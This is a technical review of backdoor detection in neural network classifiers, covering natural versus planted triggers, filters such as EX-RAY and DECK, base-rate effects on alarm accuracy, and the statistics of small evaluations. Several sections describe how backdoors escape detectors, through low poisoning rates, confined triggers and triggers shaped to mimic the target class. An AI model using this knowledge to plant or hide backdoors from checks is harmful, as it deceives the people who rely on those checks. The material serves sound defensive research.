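Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, and that these vulnerabilities did not distort TrojAI's scores. The first conclusion doesn't extend to all classifiers. Tao and colleagues found a patch that worked 93.82% of the time on a model without TrojAI's adversarial training. Five attempts with random source classes could also easily miss a weakness between one pair of similar signs. The experiment gives little support to the second conclusion, because round 11 had only one widely misjudged clean model. Round 3 had 11 such models, so it would have been a better test of whether natural vulnerabilities cause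 false positives.

A natural vulnerability can be a learned shortcut rather than a patch. For example, a model may learn that aerial photographs with a football pitch show schools, and then mistake a military base with a pitch for a school. Reese and colleagues propose measuring such shortcuts by comparing a model's error rates on two groups of pictures from the same class, such as those taken between 8 and 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. In a classifier of satellite images, they found large differences for some classes, including military facilities. But they have not tested whether detectors flag models with such shortcuts more often. Their score also counts all errors together, while a backdoor detector looks for a change that makes the model predict one particular class.

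### Comparing the trigger with the target class

Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to remove natural triggers from another detector's findings. They assume that a natural trigger consists of features that distinguish the target class from the source class, like the junco's beak, while a planted trigger usually contains something unrelated, like a yellow square.

An inner layer of an image classifier produces many feature maps, each of which records where some feature appears in the picture. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of maps that separates the two classes. Copying these maps from target pictures into source pictures must make the model answer with the target class, and copying them the other way must produce the source class. EX-RAY then finds a second set in the same way, this time separating ordinary source pictures from the same pictures with the recovered trigger. It treats the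 trigger as natural if

overlap of the two sets > β × size of the smaller set

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose four maps separate the hummingbird from the junco, five separate the hummingbird from the hummingbird with the patch, and three are in both sets. With β = 0.5, the overlap of three is more than 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the trigger counts as natural. Even if the overlap is too small, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if each set can do the other's job. It passes the model as clean if every trigger found in it is natural.

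The table shows the effect on ABS, which Liu and colleagues deliberately set to search for large triggers. "Filter" triggers change the colours of the whole picture, as Instagram filters do.

| Models | Backdoored | Flagged by ABS | Still flagged with EX-RAY | Clean | Flagged by ABS | Still flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 276 | 254 | 198 | 552 | 218 | 19 |
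| Round 2, filter | 276 | 260 | 204 | 552 | 293 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 252 | 235 | 200 | 504 | 208 | 46 |
| Round 3, filter | 252 | 213 | 149 | 504 | 334 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 143 | 137 | 105 | 504 | 355 | 53 |
| Round 4, filter | 361 | 331 | 242 | 504 | 376 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 7 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false positives. Liu and colleagues report a small increase in false negatives, of 0% to 30%, but these percentages are the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY discarded. The relative increase in misses is larger. For the round 2 polygons, misses rose from 22 to 78 out of 276 backdoored models. Overall accuracy still improved from 71% to 88%, partly because this set had twice as many clean models as backdoored ones.

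EX-RAY had a similar effect on Neural Cleanse. On round 2 models, it reduced false positives from 332 to 73 out of 552 clean models, and correct detections from 180 to 127 out of 252 backdoored models. ABS combined with EX-RAY and tuned on the training models ranked first on the hidden test models in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

EX-RAY fails when a planted trigger resembles the target class. In one backdoored model, the source and target signs differed mainly by a red or white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. An attacker can also create this resemblance on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that pictures with the trigger produced nearly the same internal activations as real pictures of the target class. In the strongest version that still left a usable model, EX-RAY caught the backdoor but also flagged 65% of 20 clean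 models. The backdoored model's accuracy was 82% in this version, compared with 89% in the weakest.

Similarly, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search for trigger words in a language model must exclude words naturally associated with the response under test.

### Hardening the model or repairing a copy

Another approach is to change the clean models so that they have fewer natural backdoors. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) targets backdoors triggered by changes to the whole picture, such as a shift in colour tone. In one ordinary ImageNet model, a barely noticeable change of tone caused 96% of the pictures of one kind of fish to be classified as birds. DECK searches for such changes between pairs of classes, then trains the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Afterwards, it takes a larger change to make the model assign a picture to the wrong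 class.

The leading detector in TrojAI's fourth image round wrongly flagged 14 clean models. Tao and colleagues hardened these models, which reduced their accuracy by only 0.10 percentage points on average, and ran the detector again. It flagged none of them and found as many backdoored models as before.

This shows that hardening can remove whatever the detector was reacting to, but a buyer couldn't repeat the procedure. The researchers knew which models were clean and hardened only those. A buyer would have to harden every suspect model, and DECK also removes planted backdoors. In another experiment, it reduced the average attack success rate of five kinds of whole-picture trigger from 97% to 5%. The buyer might end up with a safe model but wouldn't learn whether the supplier had sabotaged it. Tao and colleagues instead suggest that suppliers harden models before publishing them. A backdoor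 added later should then be easier to detect, though someone would still have to check that the supplier had hardened the model.

Lukas and Kerschbaum use repair as part of detection. They copy the suspect model and repair the copy with a small set of trusted pictures, 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10. Then they search for a trigger that makes the original predict a particular class while the copy still classifies the picture correctly. The search passes over an airplane-like pattern, which should fool both models because both still have to recognise airplanes, whereas a planted trigger should fool only the original. If the repair leaves the backdoor in the copy, the planted trigger would look like a natural pattern.

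The two-class detector by Xiang and colleagues judges a change by whether it also works on other pictures, rather than by its size. A natural pattern can cause a false alarm with this detector only if it is close to the smallest change for many individual pictures, which is unusual in clean models.

Detectors that examine only the weights, without searching for patterns, also flag clean models. In the benchmark used to test DFBScanner, a detector that relies on the average weights of the final layer flagged 11% of 210 clean models, compared with 14% for Neural Cleanse. A lower learning rate caused another detector to flag clean language models. Khilar removed these false positives by rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size, and the detector still found all 50 backdoored models.

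### How often an alarm is right

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. If r is the share of models that have a backdoor, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

r × D / (r × D + (1 − r) × F)

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports in its abstract that DFBScanner flags 97.17% of backdoored models and 0.95% of clean ones. If a model-sharing site used it to check 100,000 models, and 1 in 100 had a backdoor, it would flag about 972 of the 1,000 backdoored models and 941 of the 99,000 clean ones. About 51% of the flagged models would then have a backdoor. If only 1 in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 97 backdoored models and 949 clean ones, so about 9% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

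The table also includes two less favourable cases. The first uses DFBScanner's results on the full benchmark, where it flagged 4.19% of clean models. The second uses Neural Cleanse's results on the smaller sample, where it detected 45.33% of backdoored models and flagged 13.81% of clean ones.

| Share of models with a backdoor | DFBScanner, smaller sample: alarms that are right (%) | DFBScanner, full benchmark: alarms that are right (%) | Neural Cleanse: alarms that are right (%) |
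|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
| 1 in 10 | 92 | 72 | 27 |
| 1 in 100 | 51 | 19 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 2 | 0.3 |

Within each column, the detector is equally good at telling backdoored models from clean ones in every row. A half-and-half test population has only one clean model that could cause a false alarm for each backdoored model, while a population with 1 backdoored model in 1,000 has 999. So when an evaluator reports that 99% of alarms were right in a half-and-half test, that figure depends on the test population as much as on the detector.

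Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, and it surely differs between a well-known company's releases and anonymous uploads. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that finds 97.17% of backdoors can flag no more than about one clean model in 9,000 for 90% of its alarms to be correct.

A negative result is more reassuring. If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor and DFBScanner performs as well as reported in its abstract, only about 1 in 3,500 of the models it passes has one. The detector could therefore help people choose which models to inspect more closely, provided they have the resources to inspect the many clean models it also flags.

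The mix of clean and backdoored models can also affect the choice of threshold. DFBScanner uses the threshold that maximised the F1 score on its tuning set, which had 864 backdoored models and only 160 clean ones. A detector that flagged every model in that set would have an F1 score of 0.92. Because false alarms lower the score so little there, the threshold that maximises it may be far too sensitive when backdoors are rare.

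An owner can check an alarm with a second detector. Suppose two detectors have the rates in DFBScanner's abstract and their errors are independent. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, 91% of the models that both detectors flag will have one, compared with 9% when the owner uses only one detector. But if both flag the same clean models, the second detector doesn't rule out any false alarms. Detectors that search for triggers are likely to share some of their errors, as ABS and Neural Cleanse did with the two blue octagons.

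## Why backdoored models are missed or given the wrong target class

A detector that compares class scores misses a backdoored model if no score stands out enough, and it names the wrong target if another class has a more extreme score than the true target.

### How a rival class changes the verdict

In a simplified version of the order-statistic test, a detector gives each of ten classes a score, such as the maximum margin, where a high score is suspicious. It sets the highest score aside and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the other nine. If the highest score is more than three standard deviations above that mean, the detector flags the model.

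In this invented example, the true target is "truck", with a score of 20. Eight clean classes score 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The table shows what happens as the score of the remaining clean class, "ship", grows.

| Score of "truck" | Score of "ship" | Distance of the highest score from the mean of the rest (standard deviations) | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 7.8 | Backdoored, target "truck" | Correct detection |
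| 20 | 15 | 4.6 | Backdoored, target "truck" | Correct detection |
| 20 | 19 | 2.8 | Clean | Miss |
| 20 | 21 | 2.8 | Clean | Miss |
| 20 | 25 | 3.9 | Backdoored, target "ship" | Wrong-target detection |

"Truck" has the same score in every row. When "ship" scores 19, the detector misses the backdoor because that score widens the range it treats as normal. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 would produce a correct detection in this case, but a wrong-target detection when "ship" scores 21.

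Neural Cleanse's median-based rule would instead flag both classes with "ship" at 19, because the anomaly indices would be 4.3 for "truck" and 3.8 for "ship". An evaluator who accepted only the most extreme class would identify the correct target until "ship" became more extreme than "truck", and the wrong one after that, with no misses in between.

A detector can also miss a backdoor because the backdoor's own scores distort the null distribution they are compared with. Xiang and colleagues, whose detector scores ordered pairs of classes, therefore set the highest scores aside when they fit the null distribution. When they fitted it to all 90 scores of each ten-class model instead, correct detections fell from 71 to 36 out of 75 backdoored models.

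### Looking for the wrong kind of trigger

A search can only find triggers of the kind it can produce. Neural Cleanse blends one fixed pattern into fixed positions, which suits a yellow square but not a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure of earlier methods on unfamiliar triggers to such assumptions about the trigger. Its detector can search for changes to the network's internal features as well as to the pixels. *BEAGLE* (2023) likewise reports that a search may work against one attack but fail against another if the defender doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect.

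Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 models, with 20 models for each kind of trigger. One of them, BTI-DBF, tries to separate the features a network uses for ordinary recognition from those a backdoor uses. The table gives the number of models each detector flagged. The last column shows Xu and colleagues' repaired version of BTI-DBF.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | Repaired BTI-DBF |
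|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Different pattern for each picture (IAD) | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fewer colour levels (Bpp) | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Neural Cleanse and the original BTI-DBF failed on nearly opposite sets of attacks. Neural Cleanse would have looked perfect in an evaluation with only patches and overlays, and useless in one with only IAD and Bpp.

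Another example is the pairwise detector by Xiang and colleagues, which searches for values to add to the pixels, whereas a patch replaces them. When Yang and colleagues ran it on all-to-one CIFAR-10 models, it succeeded in every run on two triggers that are added to the image, a faint chessboard and a change to a single pixel, but never on patches. The patch models' lower poisoning rate (0.1% instead of 0.5%) may have contributed. But Xiang and colleagues had already found that their detector fails on patches, and works on them if it instead searches for a change to the features after the network's first layer.

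A detector can sometimes detect a backdoor even when it assumes the wrong kind of trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector searches for a single constant pattern, yet it had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on ImageNet models in which the trigger was a natural-looking reflection. They observe that poisoning makes a model more sensitive to other changes that lead to the target class, so a search may find a substitute for the trigger. However, they trained only a few models of this kind. On models with a warping trigger, the ROC-AUC was 0.63, although that trigger worked only 20% of the time.

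### Searches that end in the wrong place

A detector can assume the right kind of trigger and still not find it. Neural Cleanse improves its mask and pattern in small steps, so it may stop at a solution that no small step improves, even though a much smaller trigger exists. According to Lukas and Kerschbaum, it often recovers a generic pattern that barely resembles the planted one, because many unrelated patterns also make the model predict the target class. If that pattern is as large as those recovered for the other classes, the target class's score doesn't stand out.

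Yang and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that a detector's verdict on the same backdoored model can change between runs when only the search differs. They tested ten models per attack and ran detection five times on each, so every success rate would be a multiple of 10% if a model always got the same verdict. MM-BD's success rate on all-to-one patches was 82%, so it must have been right about at least one model in some runs and wrong about it in others.

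Network design can also affect detection. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four large networks and two image datasets. The trigger was a small patch, the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to detect, and it worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse still classified five of the eight backdoored models as clean. In the deeper networks, the patterns it recovered looked more like the target class than the trigger. Eight models are too few to establish a trend with depth.

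Xiang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that moved at least 80% of pictures from all other classes into the class under test. For some classes the search found no such pattern, and the mask grew until it reached a size limit. These masks distorted the median, so the researchers removed them before calculating the anomaly index.

The original BTI-DBF has a more basic flaw, which explains its results on patches and overlays. It looks for a mask over the network's internal features such that the network still classifies images correctly from the features inside the mask but fails with only those outside. But a mask that keeps every feature also meets both conditions, because nothing is left outside.

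In an example with a patch trigger, the mask values summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, so the mask separated almost nothing. Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the mask's size, which reduced the sum to 2,259. For the colour-level trigger, the penalty reduced the sum only from 7,260 to 7,148. They conclude that the colour-level backdoor has features so prominent that the original search finds them without the penalty, while a patch leaves weaker features.

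### Weak traces and the poisoning rate

The strength of these traces also depends on how many training pictures contain the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each number of poisoned pictures they tested. With five poisoned pictures in a training set of 50,000, the attack success rate was 69%, and their detector's ROC-AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 20, the attack success rate was 99% and the ROC-AUC was 0.80. Adding more poisoned pictures made little difference to either.

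For other detectors, the poisoning rate matters even when the trigger is reliable. Qiu and colleagues tested ABS on models with poisoning rates of 50%, 11% and 1.5%. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time in all of them. ABS flags a model if the trigger it recovers works on more than 88% of pictures. At rates of 11% and 1.5%, the recovered triggers worked about as poorly as those for clean models, so ABS missed the backdoors. The researchers suggest that a lower rate spreads the backdoor over many neurons, while ABS looks for one or a few neurons that control it.

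A backdoor can be hard to detect even when its attack success rate is near 100%. The rate is the share of triggered images for which the target class has the largest logit, however narrow its lead. Adding more poisoned images could keep widening that lead, which MM-BD measures, after the attack success rate has stopped rising.

Yang and colleagues chose the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked about 90% of the time. They note that UNICORN's reported detection accuracy on patches was 95% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but 54% in their tests at 0.1%. For BTI-DBF, the figures were 100% and 72%. The higher figures come from other papers, so differences in models and settings may explain part of the gap.

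They made a more convincing comparison within their own study by planting four all-to-one backdoors again at a rate of 10% and running MM-BD on the new models.

| Attack | Lower poisoning rate (%) | Correct detections at the lower rate (%) | Correct detections at 10% poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping (WaNet) | 5 | 90 | 98 |
| Different pattern for each picture (IAD) | 5 | 76 | 88 |
| Triggered training pictures keep their correct labels (LC) | 5 | 30 | 78 |
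| Fewer colour levels (Bpp) | 1 | 0 | 66 |

The last row shows how much a detection rate can depend on this one setting. MM-BD never succeeded on these models at a rate of 1% but succeeded in about two thirds of runs at 10%.

Making the trigger stronger does not necessarily change its score. Xiang and colleagues planted a chessboard pattern six times as strong as it needed to be and detected the backdoor in all 25 models. The planted pattern had an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of 1.2. The search recovered the weakest chessboard patterns that still worked, with an average norm of only 0.10, compared with 1.24 for pairs of classes without a backdoor.

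### Suppressing a class's own features

A target class can also fail to stand out because another class has unusually strong features of its own. Yang and colleagues designed class subspace orthogonalization for this case. Every class's score reflects its ordinary features, but the target class's score also reflects the trigger. If a detector suppresses each class's ordinary features before scoring it, only the target class should keep a high score.

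They illustrate the idea with a simple linear model. Each class k has a list of weights w, one per pixel, and its logit is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The detector looks for the input of length 1 that gives the largest logit. This input points in the same direction as w, so the score is the length of w.

Under some standard training methods, a clean class's weights are a sum of its own training pictures y, each multiplied by a number γ that is zero or positive. The target class's weights also include a mislabelled picture b that contains the trigger:

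clean class: w = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + …

target class: w = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + αb

Now suppose the input must be orthogonal to every training picture of the class under test, meaning that multiplying it by any of them pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero. A clean class's weights are a combination of these pictures, so its score is zero. The target class's score is the length of the part of αb that no combination of its ordinary pictures can produce.

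For example, suppose a clean class has weights of length 12, all from its own features. The target class's weights have a part of length 9 from its own features and a perpendicular part of length 5 from the triggered picture. The clean class would score 12 and the target class √(9² + 5²) = 10.3, so the detector would favour the wrong class. With the ordinary features suppressed, the clean class would score 0 and the target class 5.

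The argument assumes that the target class's ordinary pictures cannot be combined to produce the triggered one, which could easily be false in practice. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures with 3,072 numbers each, which is enough for their combinations to produce any picture. No input could then be orthogonal to all of them. The practical method avoids this problem by using only a few pictures and a penalty instead of a strict requirement.

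For each class, the method takes ten clean pictures and learns which internal features the network needs to recognise them. During the search, it penalises inputs that produce similar features. With MM-BD, the search maximises

margin − λ × average similarity

where λ is 400 and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features, with negative values counted as zero. The class score is still the margin. The same penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse and to the pairwise detector.

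To test it, Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models for each image dataset and ten backdoored models for each attack, with randomly chosen target classes. Each percentage in the table covers 50 runs and uses strict scoring. The CIFAR-10 models in the table had patch triggers, and 0.1% of the training pictures had both the trigger and a wrong label. In the "confined" attack, they also trained the model not to respond to the trigger on pictures from other classes.

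| Detector | Clean models passed (%) | All-to-one (%) | One-to-one (%) | One-to-one, confined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 80 | 56 |
| BTI-DBF, low cut-off | 0 | 72 | 84 | 60 |
| BTI-DBF, high cut-off | 40 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 94 | 48 |
| Neural Cleanse with suppression | 70 | 100 | 90 | 66 |
| Pairwise detector | 62 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Pairwise detector with suppression | 72 | 54 | 12 | 16 |
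| MM-BD | 86 | 82 | 66 | 40 |
| MM-BD with suppression | 96 | 92 | 96 | 70 |

Suppression helped MM-BD most consistently. It reduced false positives from 14% to 4% of runs and improved detection of all three attacks. A lower cut-off could not have done both. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in clean pictures, which the original MM-BD does not use. With suppression, Neural Cleanse found more all-to-one and confined backdoors but slightly fewer ordinary one-to-one backdoors, and its false-positive rate did not improve.

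The experiment also supports learning a separate set of features for each class. When the researchers used one set for all classes, MM-BD's success on the confined attack fell from 70% to 36%. A single set probably can't suppress a rival class's features without also suppressing some that the trigger uses.

Suppression should work less well when the trigger produces features that resemble those of the target class. Yang and colleagues measured this resemblance in a late layer of the network. For patches, the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target class was 0.32, compared with 0.56 among the target's own pictures. For the colour-level trigger, the values were 0.63 and 0.73, and MM-BD with suppression succeeded in only 36% of runs at the low poisoning rate. But resemblance doesn't fully predict the result. The trigger that differs between pictures had similar values, 0.58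 and 0.74, yet the detector succeeded in 84% of runs.

The researchers drew the ten clean pictures per class from the training data, which a buyer would not have. This may not matter much, because blurring the pictures or changing their colours hardly affected the results. A follow-up, *CSO-LLM* (2026), adapts the approach to language models.

### One accuracy figure for two errors

MM-BD failed on 34% of the one-to-one runs without suppression and 4% with it, but the table doesn't show whether the failures were misses or wrong-target detections. The improvement could come from fewer misses, because the target class stands out more clearly, or from fewer wrong-target detections, because the target now outranks another class that the detector used to choose. The theory predicts both effects, but the results don't show how large each one was.

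BTI-DBF is a partial exception because Yang and colleagues used two cut-offs. BTI-DBF applies a trigger to clean images and measures what share of them the model assigns to each class. The low cut-off flags a CIFAR-10 model if the largest share is above one tenth. With ten classes, the largest share is always at least one tenth, so this cut-off flags practically every model. At this setting, BTI-DBF fails in 28% of the runs on all-to-one patches, and nearly all of these failures must be wrong target classes.

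The high cut-off reduced the success rate from 72% to 12%. The cut-off does not affect which class ranks first, so if both settings used the same searches, at least 60 percentage points of the 88% failure rate were misses in which the detector ranked the true target first but passed the model as clean.

Xu and colleagues report how many models each detector flagged, but not which target classes it identified. After they adjusted UNICORN's settings, it flagged 18 of 20 models with a patch trigger, but also 6 of 20 clean ones. It may have flagged some of the 18 for the same accidental reasons as the six clean models, but readers can't check this without the identified classes.

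A detector with the same name can also work differently in the two studies. The original BTI-DBF flagged none of the clean CIFAR-10 models in Xu and colleagues' study and all of them in Yang and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues explain that it always selects the most frequent class as the target and has no rule for calling a model clean, so Xu and colleagues presumably added one. UNICORN flagged every model that Xu and colleagues tested at its default settings. Yang and colleagues used the defaults with a 90% cut-off, and it classified about half of their clean models as clean.

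A confusion matrix would show these errors, with a row for each true target, a column for each class the detector can name, and a column for "clean". Misses would appear in the "clean" column, and a class often wrongly named as the target would have high counts in its column. Neither study reports such a matrix. The three-way counts by Dong and colleagues are closer to one, but they cover small square triggers that Neural Cleanse found easily, so they are weak evidence about harder attacks.

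When a classifier often confuses two classes, a small change to an image can move it from one class to the other even without a backdoor, so the pair can be mistaken for a backdoored one. Xiang and colleagues therefore estimate how large a change would account for the existing confusion and add it to the pair's score. In one group of 25 backdoored models, this correction raised the number of correct detections from 23 to 24. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot help when two classes are very similar but the model rarely confuses them.

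### When the trigger works on other source classes

Xiang and colleagues measured how often a trigger planted on one source class also works on others. They trained 50 CIFAR-10 models to classify triggered cars as trucks, half with a four-pixel trigger and half with a faint chessboard. Many of the models also classified most triggered pictures from at least some of the other eight classes as trucks. The researchers attribute this to similarities between classes, since nothing in the training data limits the trigger to cars.

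Yang and colleagues measured the same effect in their one-to-one CIFAR-10 models. With a patch trigger, the models assigned the target class to 54% of images from classes that were neither source nor target. The rate was 58% with a chessboard trigger and only 4% with warping. In traffic-sign models with seven source classes, a patch caused 99% of images from the remaining classes to be classified as the target, so the attack was all-to-one in practice.

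The source class is hard to identify when a trigger also works on other classes. If a trigger makes the model classify both cars and ships as trucks, a search will find a small change for each pair, and the smaller of the two may belong to the wrong source. The pairwise detector identified the correct source and target in 23 of the 25 models with a chessboard trigger. In the other two, it identified the right target but got the source wrong. Across all the versions of the detector that Xiang and colleagues tried, every incorrectly identified source was a class on which the trigger worked more than 88% of the time, so these errors still reflected a real effect of the backdoor.

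Unintended misclassification can also make the target easier to find. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on images from all other classes. It succeeded on all 25 models in which the chessboard trigger had nine source classes, but on only 4 of the 25 with one source class. A lower cut-off would not have fixed this, because the anomaly indices of the models with one source class overlapped with those of clean models.

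Yet Neural Cleanse succeeded in 94% of runs on Yang and colleagues' one-to-one patches, slightly more than on their all-to-one patches. The trigger's effect on other classes is probably part of the reason, although the two studies also used different kinds of trigger. In the confined version of the attack, the share of unintended misclassifications fell from 54% to 25%, and Neural Cleanse's success rate fell to 48%.

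When Yang and colleagues confined the backdoor more strongly, unintended misclassifications fell to 12%, and the success rate of MM-BD with suppression fell from 96% on the unconfined attack to 46%. The trigger still worked on 89% of pictures from the source class. Another confined version had almost the same share of unintended misclassifications, but the detector's success rate on it was 62%. The share therefore doesn't fully determine how hard a backdoor is to detect, but a detection rate for "one-to-one" attacks is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

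## How uncertain a rate from ten or twenty models is

Suppose a detector would catch 80% of the backdoored models that a training recipe could produce. If an evaluator trains ten backdoored models with that recipe, the detector has an 11% chance of catching all ten and a 12% chance of catching six or fewer.

These percentages come from the binomial model, which treats each trained model as an independent draw from the recipe. If the detector has a probability p of being right about a new model, its probability of being right about exactly k of n models is

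C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n. An evaluator has to work backwards, from a known k to an unknown p.

### Exact intervals

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval (also called the exact interval) gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result this good or better would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would have that probability. For ten detections in ten models, the lower limit solves p^10 = 0.025, which gives 69%, and the upper limit is 100%. Over many evaluations, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

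| Result | Observed rate (%) | Exact 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 to 30.8 |
| 2 of 10 | 20 | 2.5 to 55.6 |
| 6 of 10 | 60 | 26.2 to 87.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 80 | 44.4 to 97.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 90 | 55.5 to 99.7 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 69.2 to 100 |
| 18 of 20 | 90 | 68.3 to 98.8 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 | 83.2 to 100 |
| 90 of 100 | 90 | 82.4 to 95.1 |

The earlier worked example had ten clean and ten backdoored models, with two false positives and six correct detections. The detector's true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 3% to 55%, and its true strict detection rate anywhere from 27% to 87%. The width of these ranges shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of models, so doubling the number narrows them by only about 30%, and halving them takes about four times as many models.

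Many papers instead use the formula

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

which assumes that the observed rate varies around the true one in a bell curve. For nine detections in ten models, it gives 71% to 109%. For ten in ten, it gives 100% to 100%, as if ten models had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The statistical problem is the same for detectors, since a verdict on a model is also either right or wrong.

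Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals somewhat wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples. For ten detections in ten models, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 72%, compared with 69% for the exact interval. The choice between them matters much less than avoiding the formula above. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both.

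### How many clean models a low false-positive rate needs

If a detector raises no false alarms on ten clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 31%, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% confidence interval. An evaluator needs 299 clean models without a false alarm to support a claim of "below 1%" with 95% confidence. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag none of n clean models with probability 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. This calculation uses one-sided confidence because the evaluator only wants to rule out higher rates.

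One false positive raises the requirement to 473 clean models, and two raise it to 628. A detector can also fail this test even when the claim is true. If its true false-positive rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 299 clean models, so an evaluator who expects such a rate should plan to test many more.

The largest test sets in the TrojAI image rounds that Reese and colleagues describe had 144 clean models. If a detector had flagged none of them, that would have shown only that its false-positive rate was probably below 2.1%. Screening public models requires a much lower rate. Showing that a detector meets the earlier figure of one false alarm in 9,000 clean models would take about 27,000 clean models without a false positive, which is more than all the models, clean and backdoored, in TrojAI's official sets.

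A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, and no formula can correct for an unrepresentative sample. For example, DFBScanner's 2 false positives in 210 clean models give an exact interval of 0.1% to 3.4%, which does not include its rate of 4.19% on the full benchmark.

### Fifty runs on ten models

Repeated runs of a detector on the same model should not be counted as separate results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and claims a sample of a million, despite having observed only one network. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

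How much the extra runs are worth depends on how similar the results on one model are. Let r be the correlation between two runs on the same model, and let v be the variance of a single result. The variance of the average of five runs contains five variances and 20 covariances, each equal to r × v:

(5v + 20rv) / 25 = (v / 5) × (1 + 4r)

With independent runs, it would be v/5. Correlation therefore inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + 4r, which survey statisticians call the design effect. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the general form, 1 + r × (m − 1) for m results per unit (*GYROval* (2026) credits it to the statistician Kish). Ten models with five runs each are then worth

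50 / (1 + 4r)

independent results. This effective sample size is 50 if r = 0, about 17 if r = 0.5, and 10 if r = 1, when every run on a model gives the same verdict.

Running the detector more times on the same models soon stops helping. With ten models and a correlation of r = 0.5 between runs on the same model, going from five to 100 runs per model raises the effective sample size only from 17 to 19.8. It can never exceed 20, because extra runs average out the detector's randomness but not the differences between models. Fifty models with one run each would give an effective sample size of 50. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the same problem for a language model that answers each question several times. In its example, the questions' difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, so r is 1/3 and repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

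The effect can be large in practice. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an experiment with eight tasks and 50 seeds per task, where the correlation within a task was 0.675, so the 400 results were worth about 12 independent ones. In *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), the researchers deliberately analysed one comparison in two ways. The difference was statistically significant when they counted two readings of the same trained run, along with other related results, as independent. With the correct count, the average difference was the same size but not significant.

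The formula also applies to test models that share a parent. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes ten clean models from each of five parents, and the detector's results on models with the same parent have a correlation of 0.5. The 50 models then give as much information as 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about nine, independent models. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, had the same problem with a public collection of 125 language models, made by fine-tuning 25 pretrained networks five times each. They kept one model per pretrained network and analysed those 25 as independent models.

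### A reanalysis of two false-positive rates

MM-BD in its original form passed clean CIFAR-10 models in 86% of 50 runs (seven false alarms). With feature suppression, it passed them in 96% of 50 runs (two false alarms). Both sets of runs used the same ten models. Yang and colleagues did not publish results for individual models, so the following is a reanalysis of what these totals allow.

Each model had five runs, so a single model could account for the whole five-run gap if the original MM-BD flagged it every time and the new version never did. The seven false alarms could also have come from seven different models, which would make the detector's own randomness the main cause. Since seven is not a multiple of five, at least one model was flagged in some runs but not others, so r must be below 1. We can infer little else from the totals.

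Even if all the runs were independent, the evidence for a difference would be weak. If two detectors had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 7 of 50 against 2 of 50 in 16% of comparisons, by Fisher's exact test.

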